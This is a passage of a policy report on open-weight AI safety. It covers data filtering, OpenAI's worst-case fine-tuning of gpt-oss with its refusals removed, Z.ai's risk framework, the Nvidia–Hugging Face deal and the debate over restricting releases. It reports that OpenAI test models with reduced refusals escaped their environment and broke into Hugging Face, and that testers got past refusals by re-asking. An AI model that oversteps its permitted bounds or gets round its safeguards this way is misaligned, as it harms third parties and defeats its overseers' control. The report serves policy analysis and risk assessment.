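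EleutherAI never faced a hard decision about release, because its filtered models were weaker than those already available. Larger developers could also use the method. O'Brien and colleagues found that several had mentioned filtering their pretraining data, but none had explained exactly what they removed, how much, or how they checked that it worked. A requirement to publish those details would be modest, and open-source groups might support it because they would also learn more about the training data.

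### OpenAI's worst-case estimate

OpenAI faced that decision in the summer of 2025 with its open-weight model gpt-oss. Developers had usually reported how often a new open model refused dangerous requests, but this is weak evidence of what the model can do after somebody has removed the refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss.

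OpenAI's staff assumed an attacker with real expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not build the model from scratch but could train it further. They then played the attacker, using the company's best training methods. They removed almost all refusals without harming the model's abilities, and trained one version for biology and another for hacking.

Two comparisons mattered for the decision. The first was with "High", the level at which OpenAI's own rules require stronger precautions. In biology, a model reaches High when it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI used its closed model o3 as the yardstick because it had already judged o3 to be below High. The second comparison was with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba that anyone could already download.

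On OpenAI's own biology tests, the worst-case model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on all the others. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, helped run a separate set, on which the model scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1. It scored below o3 on every cybersecurity test, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

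Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities of open models but would not substantially advance them. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model did not reach the High threshold. The company then published the weights.

The comparison with other open models was slightly unfair to OpenAI. The researchers gave only gpt-oss the worst-case training and tested its rivals more or less as published, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with the rivals. The idea of marginal risk has a more troubling weakness. If each developer shows that its model is only a little more dangerous than the last one, a series of acceptable releases can take open models past the High level. Wallace and colleagues warn of this themselves and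 advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

Such an estimate also goes out of date quickly. In August 2025 every model in the study failed the simulated attacks unless it had help. Eleven months later OpenAI's newer models broke into a real company. Although those were different models, people will also find better ways to use gpt-oss than the ones OpenAI tried, and nobody can withdraw it. Casper and colleagues put its downloads from Hugging Face at over 3 million a month.

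OpenAI had less success with filtering than EleutherAI. It filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several biology datasets. Yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a comparable OpenAI model whose data had not been reduced in the same way. Casper and colleagues infer that how well filtering works may depend heavily on how a developer does it. One plausible reason for OpenAI's result is that the remaining data still contained enough biology for the model to learn the subject. Both companies would comply with a law that only required developers to filter their data, so a good draft would require a test of the result.

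### Who decided what was safe enough

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel accept that OpenAI's approach may seem sensible, but object that it relied on the company's internal framework without external oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks and presented no comparable evaluations.

OpenAI asked outsiders about its method, and METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, made 17 recommendations on how to run the experiments. OpenAI says it adopted nine of them, but METR's table adds up to eight. METR classed six of the 17 as urgent and thinks OpenAI carried out five of those.

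METR's sixth request, the important one for anyone who wants an external standard, was for clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it didn't tell METR what they were. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval before it could publish. It removed one reference at OpenAI's request but says its conclusions did not change. METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights.

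METR's review therefore addresses only part of the objection. Outsiders improved the tests, but OpenAI alone decided what result would have been too dangerous, and no one else can check whether it kept to its own limit. A public threshold would fix that for OpenAI but would do little about DeepSeek or Alibaba unless it applied to them too.

### Research subject or condition of release

A developer makes safety a condition of release when it decides in advance which results would stop a model and gives someone the power to act on them. OpenAI came fairly close with gpt-oss, which it postponed in July 2025 for more safety tests and later released. EleutherAI's safety research is widely useful, but it doesn't show what the group would do with a dangerous model of its own.

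| Developer | Safety work or testing on record | What could stop a release | Evidence from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | Filtering method, with models and code | – | 2025 |
| OpenAI (gpt-oss) | Worst-case tests, with outside advice on method | An unpublished threshold that OpenAI applies itself | 2025 |
| Meta | Own safety framework, but no public assessment of Llama 4 against it | The framework, without a promise to publish results | 2025 |
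| Mistral | Framework for moderating what users type in; reported commitment to the EU's code of practice | – | 2025 |
| DeepSeek and Alibaba | Nothing comparable to OpenAI's tests for the models they released soon after gpt-oss | – | 2025 |
| Ai2 | Enough information about OLMo for outsiders to study its training | – | 2024 |
| Moonshot | British and American government tests of Kimi K3's cyber capabilities | – | 2026 |
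| Nvidia | Tools for testing and tracing AI agents | – | 2026 |
| Z.ai | Joint framework for open-weight risk | Proposed limits, which Z.ai may or may not apply to itself | 2026 |

A dash again means the question is open, not that the developer has no rule. The entries for Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba describe practice in 2025, which may have changed since.

Meta's entry shows why a published framework is not enough. Özcan and colleagues found that Meta had released its most advanced open models without showing how they measured up to its own framework. Meta may have assessed them privately, but a partner cannot rely on a test that only the developer has seen. Ai2, by contrast, publishes so much about how it trains OLMo that outsiders could check any claim it made about filtering, even if it has no formal limit on what it releases.

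An advocate can learn a lot by asking a developer which result would have stopped its last release and who outside the company saw the results. A developer with a real condition for withholding a release should be able to answer the first question quickly.

### Z.ai's framework

Z.ai, the Beijing company that makes the GLM models, has gone further than most, at least in what it has published. In November 2026 it released *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance. The framework points out that many existing safety procedures assume the developer can restrict access, monitor use or withdraw a model. None of that works once the weights are public, so it recommends that developers set stricter limits before release.

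The framework uses "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warnings. They cover cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. To judge how close a model is to these lines, a developer would consider where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it would enable them to do, and how well society could cope. Less capable models fall outside the framework, which should appeal to small open-source projects.

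Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks that open release makes worse, because they see no substantial evidence that it does. They say they will add it if such evidence appears. A safety advocate could reply that once the weights are published, no one can shut down every copy, whether or not publication makes loss of control more likely. This disagreement is narrower than a dispute over whether catastrophic risk exists at all.

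The framework invites other developers to build on it and does not claim to settle every conflict between openness and safety. Helping to write the framework does not by itself commit Z.ai to hold back the next GLM, but three of the company's staff did work on it. An American advocate would also have to consider how a partnership with a Chinese developer would look in Washington. Using the framework's ideas without a formal partnership would avoid most of that problem.

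People on opposing sides of AI policy already collaborate on research. *Open Technical Problems* has Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety among its co-authors. Hugging Face and EleutherAI criticised SB 1047 in a joint letter, while the Center's lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill. Stephen Casper, who worked on both *Open Technical Problems* and *Deep Ignorance*, also gave feedback on the framework from Z.ai and Concordia. Technical standards are a promising place to begin, since people who disagreed about the bill can evidently agree on what needs testing.

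### The intrusion at Hugging Face

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, closed models' guardrails against hacking hindered the people trying to stop the attack.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attacker entered through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend, gaining access to a limited set of internal datasets. The company found no sign that the attacker had altered public models or datasets. When it published the disclosure on 16 July, Hugging Face did not know which AI model was behind the attack.

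Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse logs full of real attack commands, but the closed models' guardrails could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face did not name the models; DeepLearning.AI's account, *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

The team ran GLM 5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours work that would usually take days. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs inside the company, whereas using a hosted model would have sent them outside.

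OpenAI later identified the models behind the attack as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. The company had been testing both on a hacking benchmark and had reduced their usual refusals for the test.

People emphasised different parts of the story and drew different lessons from it. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, led with the American guardrails that had hampered the defence. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, emphasised that an American model had attacked an American company, which then turned to a Chinese model for help. Hugging Face agreed with supporters of open weights that defenders need capable models they can run themselves, but was more careful about the politics, writing that "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

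Safety advocates can point out that OpenAI deliberately reduced its models' refusals for a test, and the models still got out of the test environment. Anyone can reduce an open-weight model's refusals after downloading it. If open models stay only months behind closed ones, people outside any laboratory will soon be able to run an equally capable model without refusals.

The case is strong evidence against a sudden ban on Chinese open-weight models, since a ban could have deprived an American company of the tool it used in an emergency. It is much weaker evidence that open weights help defenders more than attackers. Reading a log is easier than breaking into a network, and an attacker could also have downloaded GLM 5.2. Closed providers could also address the guardrail problem by verifying security teams beforehand and giving them fuller access. Open-source groups might accept that alongside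 open models, but probably not as a replacement for them.

### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The companies expect to complete the deal in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026). Competition authorities in the United States and Europe may examine it first.

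The sale is hard to reconcile with the record of Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, who turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia the year before and has called concentration of power the biggest risk in AI (Lilly 2026, *It's Official*). Yet according to Jensen Huang, Delangue approached him. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia acquires Hugging Face for $12.93 billion* reports that Hugging Face will keep its brand and its team will join Nvidia.

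Huang promised that Hugging Face would stay open to models from every developer and would not require anyone to use Nvidia's chips. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) quotes the pledge and commenters who think Nvidia could technically keep it while still making models run fastest on its own hardware. Nvidia already publishes more than 500 models on Hugging Face, so it would own the main platform for open models while competing with many of the developers who depend on it.

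The deal will most immediately affect how safety advocates count support. Hugging Face and Nvidia decided separately to sign the July letter and join the security alliance. Once the deal closes, an endorsement from both will count for little more than one from Nvidia alone.

The purchase may also change what Hugging Face can support. Hugging Face sells no chips and has no obvious reason to oppose export controls on them, but Nvidia has a very strong one, and its subsidiary is unlikely to contradict it in public. Nvidia would also make decisions about the platform, such as whether to remove models modified for harmful purposes and how much to disclose about an intrusion. This could turn out well, because Nvidia has far more money and says it will improve the platform's safety and model evaluation. But an advocate would need Nvidia's agreement to any measure that depends on Hugging Face.

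### After Huang's resignation

Nvidia confirmed that Huang had left the board and stepped down as chief executive, and that its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, had become interim chief executive. The board accepted his resignation on 11 November, according to The Vanguard USA's *Jensen Huang Resigns as Nvidia CEO; Colette Kress Is Interim* (2026), which draws on the company's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

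Neither the filing nor the press release gives a reason for Huang's departure. Three days earlier, the board had opened an independent investigation after reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. Being targeted does not imply wrongdoing, and the timing alone does not establish why he left.

Nvidia did not mention Hugging Face in its announcement. It said only that the board expects operations, customer commitments and product plans to continue uninterrupted. The purchase agreement is with Nvidia, so Huang's departure does not cancel it, but new management could see the deal differently.

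Huang's departure probably matters more for Nvidia's promise of neutrality than for its support of open weights. Whoever runs Nvidia will want people to use open models, because running them requires chips. Keeping Hugging Face equally useful to customers of rival chip makers is less obviously in Nvidia's interest, and Huang made that promise in a blog post. Competition authorities could make it binding as a condition of approving the sale. Safety advocates and open-source groups could ask for that together, even if they disagree about which models should be on the platform.

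Until the sale closes, Hugging Face can take its own positions. An advocate who wants its support for a testing or incident-reporting bill should ask now, get the answer in writing, and ask again once Nvidia owns the company and a permanent chief executive is in place.

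## Openness advocates who accept catastrophic risk and those who doubt it

Advocates of openness disagree about when, if ever, a developer should keep a model's weights private.

The case for restricting some releases depends on four premises:

1. A coming model will give people real help towards mass harm.
2. Nobody can recall released weights, and users can remove their safeguards.
3. Defenders will not be ready by the time open models catch up with closed ones.
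4. A restriction would work, and would cost less than it saves.

The case needs all four, so somebody who believes that AI may kill millions of people can still oppose a ban on open weights.

### Who holds which view

Nathan Lambert, who used to train open models at Ai2 and now writes the newsletter Interconnects, is a prominent doubter. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and gave access only to a fixed group of companies through Project Glasswing. Some people concluded that an open model of that strength would be too dangerous. Lambert answered them in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, and returned to the subject in July with *6 months to live for open models* (2026) and *Kimi K3*. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues more generally against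 restrictions.

Other supporters of openness take catastrophic risk seriously. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database and blogs as antirez, thinks AI could cause human extinction. David Evan Harris, a former Meta employee who has contributed to open-knowledge projects for almost twenty years, asked governments in *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI* (2023) to pause new open releases until developers met safety requirements. Özcan and colleagues, of the Centre for Future Generations, want developers to open a model only as far as they can show that it is safe.

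| | Real help towards mass harm? | Irrevocable, with removable safeguards? | Defenders too late? | Would a restriction work and be worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert | Not yet, but expects serious risk from later models | Broadly yes | Unsure; the lag is a buffer that defenders must use | Not in one country |
| AI Frontiers | Unproven | Yes | Unproven; other protections still work | No, without much stronger evidence |
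| Sanfilippo | Yes, though not from today's open models | Partly; developers can leave out dangerous knowledge | Yes, if maintainers lack access to good models | Only common rules and a joint safety body |
| Harris (in 2023) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Özcan and colleagues | Yes, from future models | Yes | Institutions are behind | Yes, if it comes in tiers |

Sanfilippo is more worried about AI than Lambert is, but he ranks open weights as the least serious of its risks. Although he fears extinction, he would probably not support a bill restricting open models.

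### Whether the next models will be dangerous enough

Lambert's doubts come partly from experience. He recalls that people called open models extremely dangerous when OpenAI withheld the weights of GPT-2 in 2019, and again when GPT-4 came out in 2023. Both scares passed, but in April he admitted that hacking is different because badly protected computer systems already exist. He allowed that cyber abuse might be a red line, above which releasing open weights becomes "morally grey".

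By July he was more confident about the present, judging in his essay on Kimi K3 that publishing Mythos's weights would do "relatively minor" harm. But he also expects far stronger models with more serious risks, and thinks an open model would be dangerous if it were alone at the frontier. He therefore disagrees with safety advocates about this premise mostly over when those risks will arrive.

One of his reasons is the cost of running such a model. In April Lambert guessed that a model of 8 trillion parameters might need about a hundred high-end chips, at roughly $10,000 a day, and warned readers not to base policy on the figure. Far fewer people can afford that than can download a file. The cost would hardly deter a successful ransomware gang, though, and attackers may not need so large a model.

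In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on a simulated company network where a complete attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. One long attempt cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Neither model is as strong as Mythos, and these are the developers' prices for hosted use, where the host could watch for abuse. An attacker who wants privacy has to find their own hardware, so Lambert's point still partly holds.

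An article in AI Frontiers makes a more principled objection, that an estimate of risk should reflect how confident anyone can be in it as well as how likely and how bad the harm is. The article cites the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which found wide disagreement among experts about loss of control and called the real-world effect of AI on pandemic weapons unclear. It concludes that even the best models gave attackers only "negligible advantages".

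That conclusion dates from August 2025 and now looks weak for hacking. In April 2026, AISI recorded some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing, from Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The article's caution about pathogens is easier to defend, because AISI warns that its cyber results don't support conclusions about other capabilities, and helping criminals steal data does not amount to helping anyone cause mass casualties.

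Harris's evidence in 2023 was not enough to support his conclusions. One of his students installed an uncensored version of Meta's Llama 2 on a laptop in 15 minutes and asked it how to build a bomb. The answers were "compelling, if not fully coherent". The episode shows that people could easily get a model without safeguards, but not that the model told the student anything they couldn't have looked up.

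### What a release adds

The usual way to deal with that problem is to ask about marginal risk. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues turned the idea into a six-step framework in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Applied to an attack on the Firefox browser, it goes roughly like this:

1. Name the threat. A criminal finds a security fix in Firefox's public source code, works out which flaw it repairs, and attacks people who don't have the update yet.
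2. Work out the risk without open models. Experts could already do this by hand, but Anthropic notes that the necessary skill in reverse engineering was scarce.
3. Look at the existing defences. Mozilla ships updates regularly and usually keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026).
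4. Look for evidence of what the open model adds. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped into working one-click attacks on six releases. Each cost roughly $1,000.
5. Ask how hard the new risk is to defend against. Mozilla could shorten the time between publishing a fix in the source code and shipping it to users.
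6. State the assumptions. The experiment doesn't show that criminals are doing this, or how many of them would have managed it with another tool.

GLM-5.3 adds a real risk here, though not a catastrophic one. Closed models can do the same work, but GLM-5.3 provides similar help without an operator who can refuse or close the account. Anthropic reports that its closed model Mythos Preview built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches and from 8 of 21 patches to the core of Windows. Anthropic has a commercial interest in warning people about this, but Epoch's result with a different model makes the finding more credible.

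The US Commerce Department reasoned in much the same way in July 2024, when its telecommunications agency found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government monitor the risks. Another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), now does some of that monitoring. CAISI assessed that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release but was significantly weaker than the best closed American models. CAISI and AISI then tested Kimi K3 together. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model did better than GLM-5.2 and helped with attacks without objecting.

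The government now has measurements it lacked in 2024, at least for hacking. They show that the danger from open models is growing but remains smaller than the danger the strongest closed models would pose if unrestrained.

The baseline also rises with every release, as OpenAI's researchers warned when they assessed gpt-oss. Özcan and colleagues give an example. In 2025 Anthropic flagged its closed model Opus 4 as potentially carrying high risk for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's open R1, updated the same month, scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure weapons knowledge, so R1 may have been less dangerous. But if it was as dangerous as Opus 4, everyone who released a similar model afterwards could truthfully claim that their release added no further risk.

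Sanfilippo relies on a version of the same argument when he says that open models appear only after testing, and after similarly capable models have been available as a service for some time. He is mostly right about the timing, but his claim about testing is too generous, given how little DeepSeek and Alibaba published about their tests in 2025.

### Nobody can take the weights back

The premise that an open model's safeguards can be removed causes the least disagreement. AI Frontiers accepts that people can remove the model's refusals "with trivial ease" and that a developer may be unable to withdraw it. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro only occasionally refused a task, and the testers got round this by asking a few more times.

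Sanfilippo offers two qualifications. The first is that developers can leave dangerous branches of science out of the training data, as EleutherAI did with biology. The second is that a model without that background can't make up for it by reading a few documents, because it can take in only a limited amount of text at once. EleutherAI's results make the second point look optimistic, since its filtered models could use dangerous information when researchers supplied it.

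He also points out that a closed model is only a few terabytes of data. One malicious employee with access could leak it, which would have the same effect as releasing the weights openly. Lambert gives a smaller example: members of a Discord group got unauthorised access to Mythos while Anthropic was still restricting it to selected partners. They didn't get the weights, so Anthropic could still shut them out. The risk of leaks is a good argument for better security at the closed companies but a poor one for open release, because a leak might never happen and a thief might keep the stolen weights private.

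AI Frontiers gives the more useful reply, treating safeguards inside the model as one protection among several. Banks can block suspicious payments, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can check their customers. Harris disagrees with the article about almost everything else, but he also suggests intervening at suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids. A bill requiring those suppliers to screen orders could therefore attract support from both camps, and it would work whichever model a criminal had used.

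### Whether defenders have enough time

The lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare. Estimates of its length vary widely, partly because people measure different things.

In June 2026 the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* cited Lambert for a lag of "only 6-9 months" and inferred that the public would have an open version of Mythos within a year. In his April essay, Lambert had actually estimated 6 to 18 months, counted from when a closed lab first has a capability internally. He mentioned 6 to 9 months only when asking whether open models were really keeping up on cybersecurity. After Kimi K3, he wrote that the gap had shrunk from a "debated" 6 to 9 months to perhaps 3 to 5. He had also told podcast listeners that he expected no open-weights Mythos this year, according to notes on PodRocket. His estimates are informed impressions,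 and he revises them quickly.

AISI measured the lag in two ways. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On simulated networks, where a model must carry out a long attack by itself, it matched a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports that Lyptus Research found a lag of 5.7 months.

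| Estimate | What it covers | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 |
| AISI, for most of 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Hacking | 5.7 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Lambert, July 2026 | General capability, his impression | 3 to 5 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

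Open models seem to lag closed ones by more on hacking than they do in general, and it isn't clear that the gap is still shrinking. Even a lag of a few months can matter a great deal. Lyptus estimates that the length of hacking task the best models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so open models that were 5.7 months behind would manage tasks about half as long as the best closed models could.

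There is some reason to doubt developers' own scores. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, it reported 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), this beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But Epoch, which combines several tests, placed the model 6 to 7 months behind. A LessWrong analysis, *How far behind are open models*, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it describes its data as imperfect.

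Defenders need time to find a flaw, write a fix, ship it and get users to install it. Mozilla has become very fast at the early steps. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 with the help of Mythos Preview, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months combined.

Installing the fixes takes longer, and Mozilla keeps bug reports private for several months largely to protect people who update slowly. If "several" means three or four, and finding and fixing the flaws takes one month, Mozilla needs four or five months to protect nearly everybody from the flaws a new model reveals. This fits within a seven-month lag but not comfortably within a four-month one. The calculation is rough, and most Firefox users probably update much sooner. But few organisations that maintain software can match Mozilla's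 security team, and few products are as easy to update as a browser. In *a year to fix security*, the programmer who blogs as jyn thinks finding and fixing the flaws is now feasible and deploying the fixes is the hard part.

Each of the 423 fixes also gives attackers a hint, because, as Epoch's experiment showed, they can use a published fix to find the flaw. The lag no longer protects anyone from this kind of attack, because an open model can already carry it out.

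Not every defender benefits from the lag. AISI describes it as a window for defenders who have access to the best closed systems. Sanfilippo complains that open-source maintainers outside the companies' cyber programmes miss bugs they could otherwise find, while attackers can improve an open model with further training. A maintainer without access may have to wait for a strong open model, which attackers will get on the same day. Safety advocates and open-source groups could reasonably join in asking Anthropic and OpenAI to admit more maintainers to these programmes.

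Defenders may gain the advantage in the longer term. In *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla says they "finally have a chance to win, decisively". Clément Delangue of Hugging Face argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a system which stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't.

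Both may be right, but about different organisations. Defenders will probably be too late where updates are slow, but may be in time where software is well run. None of this applies to biology, which has no equivalent of a browser update.

### Whether a restriction would work

Lambert thinks a ban in one country would fail because anyone with bad intentions could still get the model from abroad. Law-abiding American companies would then lose access to a model that their attackers could still use. He thinks only a global agreement could cap the capabilities of open models, and says the world isn't close to one.

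Harris answered this in 2023 by arguing that only a few governments and companies could afford to train the most capable models, so it was worth keeping them in as few hands as possible, as with nuclear weapons. He named Meta, Mistral, Stability AI and EleutherAI as publishers of open models, and most of the developers on his list were subject to American or European law. Today the strongest open models come from Beijing and Hangzhou. Harris's licensing scheme would need the Chinese government's agreement to cover the most important developers.

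Another difficulty is that his thresholds go out of date. A model would have counted as higher-risk if it met any one of several criteria, such as costing more than $100,000 to train or having more than 10 billion parameters. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the 10 billion threshold would now cover many models that nobody considers capable of mass harm. Harris expected a standards body to keep adjusting the criteria, but a law that depends on constant adjustment will worry small developers. AI Frontiers calls such thresholds a regulatory cliff, beyond which open developers face uncertain liability for what strangers do with their models.

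Governments might do better to act before models are published. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Chip controls, which Anthropic favours, are one candidate, but Sanfilippo doubts that they would stop China's progress.

Restrictions also have drawbacks that their supporters tend to neglect. According to the Stimson Center, on 12 June 2026 the White House barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, after Amazon told it that someone had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic withdrew both products because it could not easily comply. The administration had recently been in a public dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, so some people suspected a political motive. Whether or not they were right, a government that can block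 access to a model can use that power to put pressure on the company that makes it.

The Stimson Center would rather spend the effort on resilience than on restriction, and notes that the administration proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget. It concedes that Anthropic's temporary limits on Mythos may have been the right choice. Restriction also depends on resilience work, because a delay is useful only if somebody uses the time to fix things.

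Özcan and colleagues propose tiered release as an alternative to choosing between open and closed models. Safety institutes would test what a model can do in specific threat scenarios and set thresholds. The developer would make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that releasing the model is safe enough. The more convincing the evidence, the more openly the developer could release the model. Özcan and colleagues would eventually like formal international standards, but think the standards bodies are too slow to wait for.

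Z.ai took a simpler approach with GLM-5.3, holding back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models and have set no end date for that requirement. The article observes that the episode lent both sides of the debate some credibility, since a Chinese open-weight company admitted its model was risky and voluntarily delayed it, but still published it two weeks later.

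Two weeks is very short compared with the months Mozilla allows its slowest users. Epoch later used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox. A longer delay with more partners, including the maintainers of widely used open-source software, would test the idea better. It is also unclear whether any result would have made Z.ai cancel the release, and Özcan and colleagues' proposal depends on that possibility.

Sanfilippo wants to take such decisions away from individual companies altogether. He objects that a few chief executives are making hard choices for humanity because they happen to have chips and money. He proposes a joint AI safety organisation, staffed by experts from around the world and recognised by every government that hosts a frontier developer. He doesn't explain in the proposal what the organisation could do to a company that ignored it. Lambert also considers this international reach necessary,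 although the two feel very differently about the danger.

### Self-interest on every side

In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026), Yoav Artzi complains that self-interest drives this debate and keeps it shallow. Artzi, a professor at Cornell, discloses that he also works for Google DeepMind and that academic research, including his own, depends on open models.

Artzi criticizes almost everyone. He says open models undermine the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that Nvidia benefits when many companies train models and none is big enough to design its own chips. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million, which looked to Artzi like a gift to Hugging Face's own platform. He thinks a request made in a true open-source spirit would not have tied the money to that platform.

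Lambert is harsher about Anthropic. On 12 July he accused it of using complaints about distillation as a pretext to seek what amounted to a ban on nearly all Chinese open-weight models. Dario Amodei denied this two weeks later, but his denial doesn't affect Lambert's underlying point that Anthropic would profit if its Chinese competitors disappeared.

None of this shows whether the premises are true. Artzi accepts that the security concerns are valid and compares the choice to one between leaving a pistol on the table and locking it in a cabinet.

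Lambert's most useful contribution is to ask who pays for open models. Volunteers can write open-source software in their spare time, but training a frontier model requires someone to pay for chips and electricity. He suspects that some of the money comes from Chinese industrial policy, though he admits that outsiders can't know how much. If so, the supply of strong open models depends partly on decisions in Beijing. Xi Jinping publicly committed China to open-source AI in July 2026, and Lambert infers that the Chinese government sees no meaningful risk in current models. It may instead see a risk but value market share more. If the government changed its position, that could lengthen the lag more than any American law would.

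### The power to refuse a release

The two groups disagree about the fourth premise, especially about whether anyone should be able to stop a release. They are much closer on testing. AI Frontiers would accept, if necessary, a duty on frontier developers to get outside evaluations before release, share the findings with bodies such as CAISI or AISI, and document the reasons for their decision. It sees few good public-interest objections to this. Lambert wants a rapid programme to enable governments and other independent bodies to evaluate models. Both would leave the final decision with the developer, whereas Harris wanted regulators to be able to block a release, and Özcan and colleagues want release to depend on demonstrated safety.

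A bill that requires tests and publication could therefore win over some of the doubters, but adding a veto would probably lose them. A safety advocate could propose the testing duty first and use the results to argue for any stronger measures.

Lambert has described evidence that might change his mind. In his April essay, he wrote that if open models were keeping up on hacking and Mythos had given defenders little help, people should look for ways to monitor those specific capabilities and, if needed, regulate them. The measurements since then partly meet the first condition. Mozilla's record is evidence that Mythos did help defenders, though only for one unusually capable organisation. An agreement that bound Chinese developers would also remove Lambert's main practical objection. Changing the position in AI Frontiers would take strong evidence that open release materially increases the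 risk of catastrophe and that cheaper measures can't deal with it.

On the other side, Harris said he would let developers release models they could show to be safe from harmful repurposing. Özcan and colleagues ask for credible evidence that safeguards work. A tamper-resistant safeguard that held up against determined attackers should satisfy both. Evidence that criminals switch to whatever a restriction doesn't cover would also weaken their case, because the danger would remain and the rule would have no benefit.

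Sanfilippo expects the first serious AI accident to happen inside a closed lab, during a test or through an employee's mistake. The July intrusion, which began in an OpenAI test, fits that expectation. A similar attack by someone running a downloaded model would be evidence against it.

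## Free-software groups against open-weight companies over California's SB 1000

Open-source organisations also disagree about laws that have little to do with catastrophic risk. In the summer of 2026, GitHub (Microsoft's code-sharing site), Mozilla, Hugging Face and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs told California's legislators that SB 1000, a bill on labelling AI-generated media, conflicted with open-source licences. The companies claimed to be defending open source. So did Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that defends free software, but it publicly denied any such conflict and urged its readers to write to the bill's sponsor.

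### What the bill would change

California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024 to help people recognise deepfakes. The Act was a response to faked pornography, scams and political disinformation, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026). It applied to anyone who produced a generative AI system with more than a million monthly users. These providers had to mark the images, video and audio their systems made with a hidden, machine-readable disclosure of the provider, the system and the time of creation. They also had to offer the public a free tool for detecting AI-generated content.

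Such a disclosure is of little use if a customer can switch it off, so the Act required providers to bind licensees by contract to keep the system's ability to add disclosures. A provider that knew a licensee had removed this ability had 96 hours to revoke the licence, and the licensee then had to stop using the system.

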